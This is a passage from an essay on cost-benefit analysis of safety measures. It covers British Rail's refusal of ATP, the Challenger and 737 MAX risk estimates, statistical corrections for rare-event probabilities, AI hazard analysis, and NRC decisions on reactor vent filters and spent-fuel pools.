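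Southall is therefore weak evidence against the refusal, because a decision to fit ATP everywhere would not have switched on the equipment already in that cab. The refusal may still have contributed indirectly, because a company has little incentive to perfect a system that the rest of the railway has rejected. Before the crash, nobody had been committed enough to bring the pilot fully into operation, and Great Western had come close to abandoning it.

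The crash at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station, in October 1999 was much worse. A Thames Trains service passed a red signal and collided with an express, killing 31 people. ATP would have prevented this crash too. Thames Trains had commissioned its own cost-benefit study of ATP the year before, and studies of the Paddington–Didcot line had concluded the system was not worth its cost there.

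### The cheaper system

The device that Mawhinney promised became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses two pairs of radio loops on the track. The first pair, some way before the signal, checks the train's speed. If the signal is red and the train gets from one loop to the next too quickly, the brakes come on. The second pair, at the signal, stops a train that passes a red light at any speed. With good brakes, a train doing 74 miles per hour should stop within the standard 200 yards of spare track beyond the signal. About a third of the network allowed speeds above 75 miles per hour, so TPWS could not match ATP. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall.

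The government had already made TPWS compulsory in the summer before the crash at Ladbroke Grove, and Railtrack responded to the crash by promising to finish fitting it sooner. Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, for about 20% of the cost of ATP. Hansard for 19 October 1999 gives an estimate of £130m to £155m for equipping cabs and signals and training drivers. By 2001 the estimate had risen to more than £450m, and Evans later used £550m.

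The increase in cost changed the result of the cost-benefit calculation. Using Evans's estimate of its benefits, TPWS would have cost roughly £2m per death prevented at the price the government expected in 1999, below the £2.65m that the HSE used when it assessed the rule. At £550m, the figure is about £11m per death prevented, and BBC (2003) coverage put it at £10m. The railway had refused ATP at £14m per death prevented and then bought a substitute that cost nearly as much on the same measure.

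| System | Cost | Safety benefits | Benefit per £1 or $1 spent | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain (refused) | £482m | £57m | £0.12 | £14m |
| TPWS, Britain (fitted) | £550m | £99m | £0.18 | £11m |
| Positive Train Control, US (fitted) | $13.2bn | $674m | $0.05 | $165m |

The last column is calculated from Evans's figures by subtracting savings on damage and disruption from the cost and counting injuries as fractions of a death. The comparison is approximate, because the ATP figures are discounted at 8% a year and the TPWS figures are not. The American system is a version of ATP that Congress ordered in 2008 after a crash in California killed 25 people. Its cost per death prevented is above $100m, the level at which Viscusi thought a rule might cause more deaths than it prevented.

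TPWS seems to have worked. It was installed in 2002 and 2003, and Evans found no fatal accident of the kind ATP would prevent from then until early 2012. The success of TPWS also weakened the case for full ATP, because the two safeguards overlap. In 2002, with TPWS on its way, an industry report estimated that installing a more advanced system early would cost £75m per life saved. RAIL magazine cites an industry estimate that collisions after trains pass red signals now kill 0.55 people a year on average. At the 2009 value of a life, eliminating that risk would be worth less than £1m a year.

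Railway planners expected to rely on some of the extra TPWS equipment only until 2009. According to the rail regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, that equipment will remain in use for many more years. The industry's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) describes full protection as decades from completion.

### The case for and against the refusal

Evans defends the refusal by arguing that British drivers were already very good at obeying signals, so ATP could prevent only the rare crashes that remained. It also needed costly equipment on every train and along the track. He concedes that the 8% discount rate was too high, but thinks British Rail underestimated the cost.

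More seriously, British Rail's analysis left out the possibility of an accident far deadlier than any ATP could have prevented in the past. Its 1994 report noted that the worst of those, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people, and that it was easy to imagine one ten times as bad. The board considered this a crucial issue but saw no ready way to quantify it. Riddington and colleagues show how much such catastrophes might matter, using a record of 480 accidents in which the three worst account for 29% of all casualties, with injuries again counted as fractions of a death.

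If British Rail had raised the value of a life from £784,000 to £2m, added catastrophes in that proportion and cut the discount rate to 3%, the benefits would have come to about £180m. That is three times Evans's figure but still well below the £482m cost, so the calculation would still have supported the decision not to fit the system nationally. With these more generous figures, however, a multiplier of three would be enough to reverse that decision.

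ATP could be worth its cost on a single busy line. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of ATP between Paddington and Didcot a thousand times, drawing the number and severity of accidents at random. In the scenario they thought most likely, ATP produced an average gain of £10.8m, but its benefits exceeded its costs in only 48% of the runs. Most runs had no very bad crash, so the money looked wasted, but a few had a disaster that ATP would have prevented.

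Riddington and colleagues think conventional analysis would miss this result because it would come closer to the median, a loss of £0.6m. That seems wrong, because conventional analysis uses the average and so would also have supported ATP with the same inputs. The result depended mostly on the inputs. With the least favourable set, an 8% discount rate and a £1m value of life, the average was a loss of £6.4m. Still, the result suggests that refusing ATP nationally could have been right even if refusing it on the line through Ladbroke Grove was wrong, a possibility Mawhinney had left open.

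After the crashes, John Uff, an engineering lawyer and professor, and Lord Cullen, a judge, held a joint inquiry into train protection. They supported TPWS and a timetable for a newer system, but did not recommend extending British Rail's ATP, because European law would soon require the newer system. They accepted that full protection would cost many times more than cost-benefit analysis could justify. In Dyer's summary, they reasoned that decision-makers have to consider how the public reacts to catastrophes, and that people find some consequences so abhorrent that the risk must be reduced whatever the cost. Uff and Cullen also doubted that a fragmented industry would install the equipment without a legal deadline, since British Rail had taken from the 1950s to the 1980s to finish fitting the older warning system.

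Evans has evidence against the first reason. Three British studies asked people how they valued preventing deaths in different kinds of accident, and none found that people put a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents. One found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even after Ladbroke Grove. When BBC reporters told passengers at a London station that taxpayers would fund TPWS at £10m per death prevented, the passengers were shocked. A government may decide to spend more on preventing rail crashes than people say this is worth, but the same money could prevent more deaths on the roads. The argument about deadlines is stronger, because it applies even to safeguards that pass the cost-benefit test.

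### What hindsight can prove

One crash is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. Trains passing red signals caused fewer than one fatal accident every two years on average. There were three between the refusal and the end of 1999, including a collision near Watford Junction in August 1996 that killed a passenger. Three in under five years is above the average, but chance alone could easily produce it. The death toll at Ladbroke Grove was extraordinary, but British Rail had described an accident of that size in 1994. Failing to quantify such an accident was a fault in its analysis, whether or not one later happened.

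The deaths also don't show that ATP would have been good value. Even if it had prevented all 39 deaths in the three crashes, its net cost of £450m would have been about £11.5m per death prevented, before counting injuries. This calculation favours ATP because it assumes that British Rail would have finished the work in time and that the equipment at Southall would have been switched on. It leaves out later crashes that ATP might have prevented, but TPWS has since dealt with most of that risk.

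The delay in fitting TPWS is harder to defend. Mawhinney refused ATP partly because there were better ways to spend the money, and by March 1995 engineers were already drawing up a specification for TPWS, the cheaper device. The project then slowed during privatisation. Trials did not begin until 1998, when the system was more complex and expensive than planned, and the railway finished fitting it eight years after the refusal. At the price the government still expected in 1999, TPWS passed the cost-benefit test that ATP had failed, and it would have stopped the train at Ladbroke Grove.

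## Estimating the chance of an accident that has rarely or never happened

British Rail's analysts could work out a rough yearly figure for crashes caused by trains passing red signals because enough of them had happened, although the figure left out the worst case. Many expensive safeguards protect against accidents that have no such history. Safeguard B, which protects against a $10bn loss, is worth buying only if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2,500, so someone has to judge whether it is.

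### Where small probabilities come from

Analysts usually combine accident records, fault trees and expert judgement. Dividing the number of failures in a record by the number of trials gives a rate. A fault tree breaks an unprecedented accident into smaller failures that have happened before. Suppose a refinery burns down only if a valve leaks, the gas ignites and the sprinklers fail. If the valve leaks once in ten years, one leak in 20 ignites and the sprinklers fail one time in 50, the chance of losing the refinery is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

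The method is attractive mainly because each of those inputs comes from ordinary experience. But multiplying them is correct only if the failures are unrelated. An earthquake that cracked both the valve and the sprinkler pipes would make the fire much more likely than the tree's estimate. The tree also omits any cause that nobody thought of.

Where data are missing, analysts rely on expert judgement, for example to estimate how often a tired operator will misread an alarm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debate, argues that decision-makers have to use the probabilities in cost-benefit analysis, even though these are often imprecise and contested, because doing nothing is also a choice.

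### What a clean record can rule out

If an accident has a chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest *p* that fits reasonably well with a clean record:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a plant has run for 50 years without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is no more than about 6%. This is an upper limit, not necessarily a likely figure. If the chance were any higher, the probability of 50 years without an accident would be less than 1 in 20.

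Suppose that B's $4m is an annual cost and that the chance it removes is an annual chance. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an accident, and ruling out the break-even chance of 1 in 2,500 would take about 7,500. No company has a record that long. A plant would have a 95% chance of running for 50 years without an accident if the annual chance were 1 in 1,000, and a 99.5% chance if it were 1 in 10,000. A clean 50-year record is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, although B is worth its cost only in the first.

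Pooling records from similar plants helps, since 300 plants observed for ten years provide 3,000 plant-years of data. Airlines and car makers can learn a lot this way. Pooling works less well for a refinery with an unusual layout, or for any technology that changes before it has built up a long enough record.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only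 one.

The gap between the engineers' and managers' estimates of risk is large enough to decide almost any argument about a safeguard. Suppose that losing a shuttle costs $3bn and a redesign would halve the risk over the next 50 flights. The redesign is worth $750m if the chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the redesign is worth only $750,000, which might not cover the staff time needed to plan it.

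The shuttle had flown 24 times without loss before the accident, which was too few flights to settle the matter. The rule of three puts the upper limit from such a record at about 12% per flight. Feynman therefore looked at earlier flights of other rockets, of which 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success with a crew aboard was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

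The disagreement over the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, was just as wide.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, for undiscovered faults alone | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
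| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that period. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of a surprise at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

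Feynman also used the near misses, from which an analyst can learn far more than from a count of safe returns. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights. Because the worst erosion was only a third as deep as the erosion that made a ring fail in tests, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that NASA had not designed the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam when a bridge carries its expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The shuttle had completed 24 flights successfully, but several of them were failures when counted as tests of the seal.

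Although one crash was weak evidence about British Rail's probabilities, the loss of Challenger was strong evidence about NASA's, because the engineers' and managers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights, while the managers' implied a 1 in 4,000 chance. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68.

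### Fifteen more crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it calculates the nose is too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

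According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a 737 Max fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the directive in force, unless Boeing changed the software. The committee puts that life at 30 years, which works out to a crash every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, or one every three years.

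The aircraft kept flying because the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. In a risk form printed with the record of a hearing (House Transportation Committee, 2020), it concluded that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until then. With the 30-year figure, the forecast comes to one crash for every 9,400 years that an aircraft is in service. About 390 aircraft flying for seven months make about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the fix was only about 2%.

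At about 190 deaths per crash, that is an expected loss of four or five lives, or about $45m at the usual American value of a life. Across the fleet, this is less than $17,000 per aircraft per month, surely much less than an airline loses by grounding a new jet. Anyone who trusted the FAA's forecast and used ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have kept the MAX in the air, though the FAA may not have reasoned this way.

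That trust was misplaced, because the forecast assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about this. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the forecast would rise to about 150 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July 2019 would rise to more than 20%.

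The aircraft's record also gave reason to doubt the forecast. Airlines had about 240 of the aircraft when the Lion Air flight crashed, 19 months after the FAA certified the model, so the fleet had been in service for at most 380 aircraft-years. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash that early was about 4%. The directive was supposed to lower the risk, so the forecast rate could be lower than the rate up to then, but to explain the whole difference, the directive would have had to make flying the MAX about 25 times safer.

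On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* says that some FAA engineers then estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if the aircraft kept flying unfixed. For a fleet of 387 aircraft, that is one crash per 220 aircraft-years, more than 40 times the December rate. Officials set the estimate aside because it lacked detailed flight data. They grounded the MAX three days after the crash, later than any other major regulator.

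AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the transport department's inspector general judged the FAA less harshly, finding that it had been waiting for better data, not overriding its staff. The aircraft kept flying while the FAA waited, and if the engineers were right, each day carried a 1-in-200 chance of another crash.

The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, defended the December decision by saying that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. The agency also told the committee that the risk analysis was only one of its tools, and that work on a redesign had begun before the analysis was finished. The point about the redesign is fair, but the directive is a poor defence because the forecast of 15 crashes already took it into account.

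The inspector general's recommendations include revising the handbook for these analyses and training the engineers who do them (HSToday). A separate independent review could not examine the 737 MAX calculation because FAA managers declined to discuss it (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

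The FAA's error was in one input. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument about any report that gives a very small probability. Such a report gives the chance of a disaster assuming that its own reasoning is sound. The chance that matters also includes the possibility that the reasoning is flawed:

*P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)*

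Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe when a report is flawed is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, so it makes up almost all of the total risk.

If anything, one in a thousand underestimates the share of reports that are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they give the wrong dose in 1–2% of drug administrations. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons because their model left out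 reactions in one form of lithium.

Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York switched on a new particle collider, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it reported. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, even though nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't.

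Tegmark and Bostrom later repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit. This result favours the physicists, though it is less often presented that way. A flawed safety argument can still have a correct conclusion. How often this happens is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be.

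Suppose the company's analysts report a 1-in-10,000 chance of the $10bn loss that safeguard B is meant to prevent, and their analysis has a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If it is wrong and the real chance is 5%, the overall chance rises to about 6 in 10,000 and B is worth $6m, more than its $4m cost. If the real chance is instead 0.1%, B is worth only about $1m. B is worth its cost only if the real chance when the analysis is wrong is above about 3%, and nobody has data to show whether it is. B may also fail to prevent the accident if the analysts misunderstood how it would happen.

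Ord and colleagues answer several objections. Uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The argument doesn't forbid every action, because although dropping a pencil could in theory end the world, so could not dropping it. An analyst can also reduce the chance of a hidden flaw by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. Even someone who thinks Ord and colleagues' approach is 90% likely to be mistaken should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

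The argument makes little difference to an ordinary risk. If the reported chance is 10%, allowing for a flawed model might make it 10.001%. The argument has most force against astronomically small figures, because no human argument is reliable enough to support them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk on collider safety.

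### The optimizer's curse

Errors in an estimate can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the option picked is usually one whose value was overestimated. Suppose that three projects are all worth nothing, and that the estimates are typically off by $1m (one standard deviation) in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will be $850,000 on average. With 30 projects the figure is about $2m, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The effect is smaller when the projects differ in true value, which remained the case after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

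This counts against speculative safeguards in particular. A list of proposals to prevent disasters will contain some enormous estimated benefits, all of them very uncertain, and ranking puts the most exaggerated near the top. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. In the simplest case:

*adjusted value = typical value + weight × (estimate − typical value)*

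*weight = (spread of true values)² ÷ [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²]*

A company might be considering safeguards whose true values average $1m, with a spread of $1m. An analyst estimates that one of them, B, is worth $10m, with a typical error of $3m. The weight on the analyst's estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the adjusted value is $1.9m and the company should not pay $4m for B. If the typical error were only $1m, the weight would be 50% and the adjusted value would be $5.5m, so B would be worth buying at that price.

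The weakness of this method is that it compares B with everyday safeguards such as sprinklers and handrails, which probably vary in value much less than protection against rare disasters does. If the spread were $5m instead of $1m, the original estimate of $10m would shrink only to about $7.6m. A company that makes this comparison assumes in advance that no safeguard it buys can be worth very much.

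### Which argument applies

The correction that matters depends on how the estimate is being used. If a manager cites a tiny calculated probability as the reason for refusing a safeguard, that probability should be raised to allow for the chance that the model is flawed. A safety team that has searched through dozens of ideas and proposes the one with the largest estimated benefit should lower that estimate to allow for the optimizer's curse. Both corrections can apply to the same safeguard, and the result then depends on which error is bigger.

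The remedy for the optimizer's curse raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones, so it does not always weaken the case for safeguards. A manager who chooses the most comforting of several risk estimates is also optimising. At NASA, estimates of the chance of engine failure ranged from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000, and the managers held the lowest. Feynman used the record of 2,900 earlier rocket flights to move an implausible estimate towards the normal failure rate for rockets. This adjustment, which is very close to what Smith and Winkler recommend, strengthened the case for safeguards.

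Neither argument helps much when there is no sensible comparison. People then tend to raise what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, the worry that someone can justify any demand by naming a large enough disaster, however small its chance. The worry is reasonable when nobody can connect the claim to a plausible cause, but it is a poor reason to dismiss an engineer who has found one, such as eroded seals.

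### Numbers for AI

*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with Challenger, arguing that neither case had large statistical trials to draw on and that the two differ only in degree. It also rejects the charge of Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If so, the possibility of a flawed model matters less for AI than for particle colliders. The larger problem is deciding between figures that are all big enough to take seriously. Removing a 5% chance of death is worth a hundred times as much as removing a 0.05% chance, so the two figures would justify very different amounts of spending.

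The record is too short to narrow down the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills a thousand people. Language models came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if no such accident has happened in the four years since, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 75% a year. The rule is inaccurate for so few years, but the exact calculation still allows any yearly chance from almost zero to 53%. The early years are also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which can do things that those of 2022 could not.

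Without a useful accident record, organisations have to estimate the chance of an accident from fault trees and judgement. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards. Thresholds let developers act without first agreeing on a probability, but they don't measure how much risk a safeguard removes, so developers can't use them to calculate the ratio of cost to risk reduction.

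A workshop forecast covers only the hazards that participants thought of, and its range reflects their disagreement about those hazards. Mylius recommends systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts instead go through every instruction that a person or program in a system can give, and work out what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. This produces a list of possible failures, but not their probabilities. When Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents.

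## Harms left out of the calculation, and losses with no upper limit

To calculate an expected loss, analysts need a probability and a price, and some harms are much easier to price than others. A wrecked turbine has a replacement cost, but analysts may have no agreed way to value the loss of a town that nobody can live in for thirty years, so they describe it in words and leave it out of the sum. This has the same effect on the total as pricing it at zero. If a safeguard costs $4m and prevents $3m of priced damage, the calculation will show a net loss of $1m, even if an unpriced harm was the main reason for proposing the safeguard.

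### Filters on reactor vents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem after the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors melted down. Thirty-one American reactors had the same or a similar type of containment, the shell around a reactor that is meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. For one American plant of this type, a study put the chance of the containment failing after a meltdown at about 75%. Operators can open a vent to keep pressure from bursting the containment, but if the fuel has already melted, the vent lets radioactive material out.

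The NRC's staff considered two safeguards in 2012. A stronger vent that would keep working after a meltdown would cost about $2m per reactor. A filtered vent, which would also catch most of the radioactive material on its way out, would cost about $15m. In the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, the staff assumed that each reactor had a 1-in-50,000 chance per year of an accident in which the vents would help. They measured harm to the public in person-rem, a unit that adds up the radiation dose of everyone exposed, and valued each person-rem at $2,000. On average, the filter would prevent 8.2 person-rem a year. The reactors had about 25 years left on their licences, which count as 17.6 years after discounting at 3%:

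*public health benefit = 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6 ≈ $290,000*

The staff worked out the other benefits in a similar way.

| Per reactor | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $150,000 | $290,000 |
| Workers' health | $11,000 | $19,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $348,000 | $600,000 |
| Property at the plant | $268,000 | $430,000 |
| **Total benefit** | **$0.78m** | **$1.34m** |
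| **Total cost** | **$2.03m** | **$16.13m** |
| Total benefit if accidents are ten times as likely | $7.77m | $13.39m |

Both safeguards failed the test. The filter cost 12 times its calculated benefit, and would have failed even if accidents were ten times as likely. The staff recommended it anyway, arguing that nobody could predict well how a meltdown would unfold, that a filter would reduce the need to evacuate people, and that most other countries with these reactors had fitted filters or planned to. The staff "was not able to assign numerical values" to such considerations. For the filter to be worth its cost, these considerations had to be worth about $14.8m per reactor, or 11 times the benefits the staff had priced.

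In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vent but not the filter, and told the staff to start work on a possible filtering rule, according to a letter to Congress from the chairman, Macfarlane (2013). Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, reports that they voted 4–1 against ordering filters, with Macfarlane in the minority. The stronger vent had failed the cost-benefit test too, because it cost 2.6 times its priced benefit, so the commissioners were evidently willing to give unpriced benefits some weight. Their decision also made the filter look worse, because with the stronger vent in place, a filter would add only about $560,000 of priced benefit for another $14m.

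Two years later the staff dropped the recommendation, for several reasons given in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (Satorius, 2015). More detailed modelling had lowered the estimated chance of a meltdown after a long power cut. Plants were also preparing to pump water onto melted fuel, which would prevent many containment failures without a filter. In some accidents, radioactive material would escape without passing through the filter. These are good reasons that would have weakened the case for filters whatever the unpriced benefits were worth. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment on the idea, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who wanted the filters.

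### What the vent calculations missed

The filter's benefit depended heavily on how bad a meltdown would be. In one of the staff's scenarios, an accident contaminated 72 square kilometres and did $850m of damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation, where the plant's own water systems caught little of the radioactive material, the economic cost was $33bn. If every meltdown were that bad, the filter's priced benefit would be almost $15m, close to its cost. The staff were also considering raising the value of avoiding a person-rem of radiation exposure to $4,000. That would add only about $300,000 to the benefit in the ordinary case, but in the pessimistic case it would bring the benefit to nearly $18m and the filter would pass the cost-benefit test.

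The NRC staff counted radiation doses only within 50 miles of the plant. Satorius mentioned in a footnote that the 2015 analysis left out sabotage and terrorism. Engineers can't work out the chance of an attack from equipment failure rates, but leaving attacks out treats that chance as zero, which is certainly too low. After Fukushima, reactors far from the accident also shut down. The staff noted that similar shutdowns in the United States would raise the benefit of a filter, but they considered this only in a side calculation.

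Before it compares costs and benefits, the NRC normally asks whether a safeguard such as the filter would improve safety substantially, and it judges this partly by its safety goals. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death that people living nearby already face from other accidents and from cancer. Satorius reported that, even without a filter, the cancer risk was less than a tenth of the limit, and that the goals would still be met if people sheltered at home instead of evacuating. Because the risk was so low, the filter would not have counted as a substantial improvement even if it had been free.

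However, the safety goals count deaths, and much of the damage from a nuclear accident comes from people losing their homes and land. The staff calculated how much land would become uninhabitable and how many people would have to stay away, and the filter did better on both measures. But neither measure counted towards the goals, so these benefits had no effect under the decision rule.

### Moving spent fuel out of pools

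Spent reactor fuel stays hot for years, and plants keep it in pools of water, often packed closely together. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could overheat, catch fire and release radioactive material. One safeguard is to move older fuel sooner into dry casks, which are heavy air-cooled containers, leaving less fuel in the pool to burn.

In November 2013 the NRC's staff concluded that moving spent fuel from pools to dry casks sooner would bring only a minor safety benefit and not be worth its cost, according to a summary of the NRC's *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue*. *NRC Decides Against Expedited Transfer of SNF to Dry Casks* (Dillon, 2014) reported that the commissioners agreed by 4–1 the following May. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the decision because even the crowded pools met the safety goals with "orders of magnitude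 margin".

The engineering argument against moving old fuel out was strong. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in the accidents the staff studied, fuel could cause a release only during the first few months after it left the reactor. After that, air alone could keep it cool for at least 72 hours. Moving old fuel out would leave the newest and hottest fuel where it was. According to NRC (2014) slides, the staff also chose conservative assumptions, which made the benefit of moving the fuel look larger.

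This mostly concerns the chance of a fire, whereas critics were worried about its size. A fire that spreads through a full pool can release much more radioactive material than one that spreads through a half-empty pool. In *Nuclear safety regulation in the post-Fukushima era*, Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) argued that the NRC's screening did not properly account for contamination over large areas, and they considered it critical to end dense packing in 90 American pools. Brian Wagner, a member of the NRC's staff, objected that the NRC's conclusion seemed to rest on an estimate that stopped at 50 miles. His dissent is quoted in a letter from critics on the website of NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

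Wagner's objection matters more for pools than for vents. A 50-mile limit has little effect on the estimate for a small leak, because most of the harm is nearby. For a very large fire, it could leave out most of the people affected, and those are the fires that emptier pools would do most to prevent. Critics also objected that the NRC had left out sabotage. The omission is strange because, as *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* pointed out, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had revived the debate about the pools.

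The NRC may still have made the right decision, because if a fire is unlikely enough, even a far higher estimate of the damage won't justify the expense. A cheaper option was to surround each hot bundle of fuel with eight cooler ones. The commissioners told the staff to inform plants that this might make the pools safer, according to an NRC decision memorandum, but did not require plants to do it.

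### Unpriced benefits in American rules

American agencies often adopt rules without pricing all the benefits. Of 30 major rules that the White House budget office reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year, 36.7% "did not quantify either costs or benefits", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

The law professors Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, find this puzzling, since an agency that hasn't priced the benefits can't know whether they exceed the costs. They think it may lead to both too little regulation and too much. An agency that ignores unpriced benefits will reject some good rules, while one that lets them fill any gap can justify almost any rule. The NRC staff risked too much regulation in their first recommendation on filters, because they relied on unpriced benefits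 to cover a $14.8m shortfall without evidence that the benefits were worth that much.

In earlier work, Masur and Posner praised cost-benefit analysis for making decisions "relatively automatic" once markets and surveys have supplied the values. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) opens with that passage and goes on to discuss how often the values are missing. When a benefit has no value assigned, someone has to decide what it is worth, and a table that shows only the priced benefits can hide that decision.

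The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in January 2026, when it ended its decades-old practice of putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. Long-term exposure to these pollutants can cause heart and lung disease and early death. The agency announced the decision in a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said that not pricing a health effect did not mean ignoring it. The agency promised to start pricing again once its models met "rigorous" standards.

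A single figure can hide a lot of uncertainty, as the agency says, but an analyst can show that uncertainty by giving a range. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis of the turbine rule put the benefits at between $27m and $92m a year. Zero is a worse estimate than any figure in that range. Compliance costs are uncertain too, and agencies still put a dollar value on them. Newsday reports that the EPA had estimated benefits of up to $77 for every dollar spent under an earlier rule on fine particles. Even if that estimate was ten times too high, the benefits would have been several times the cost.

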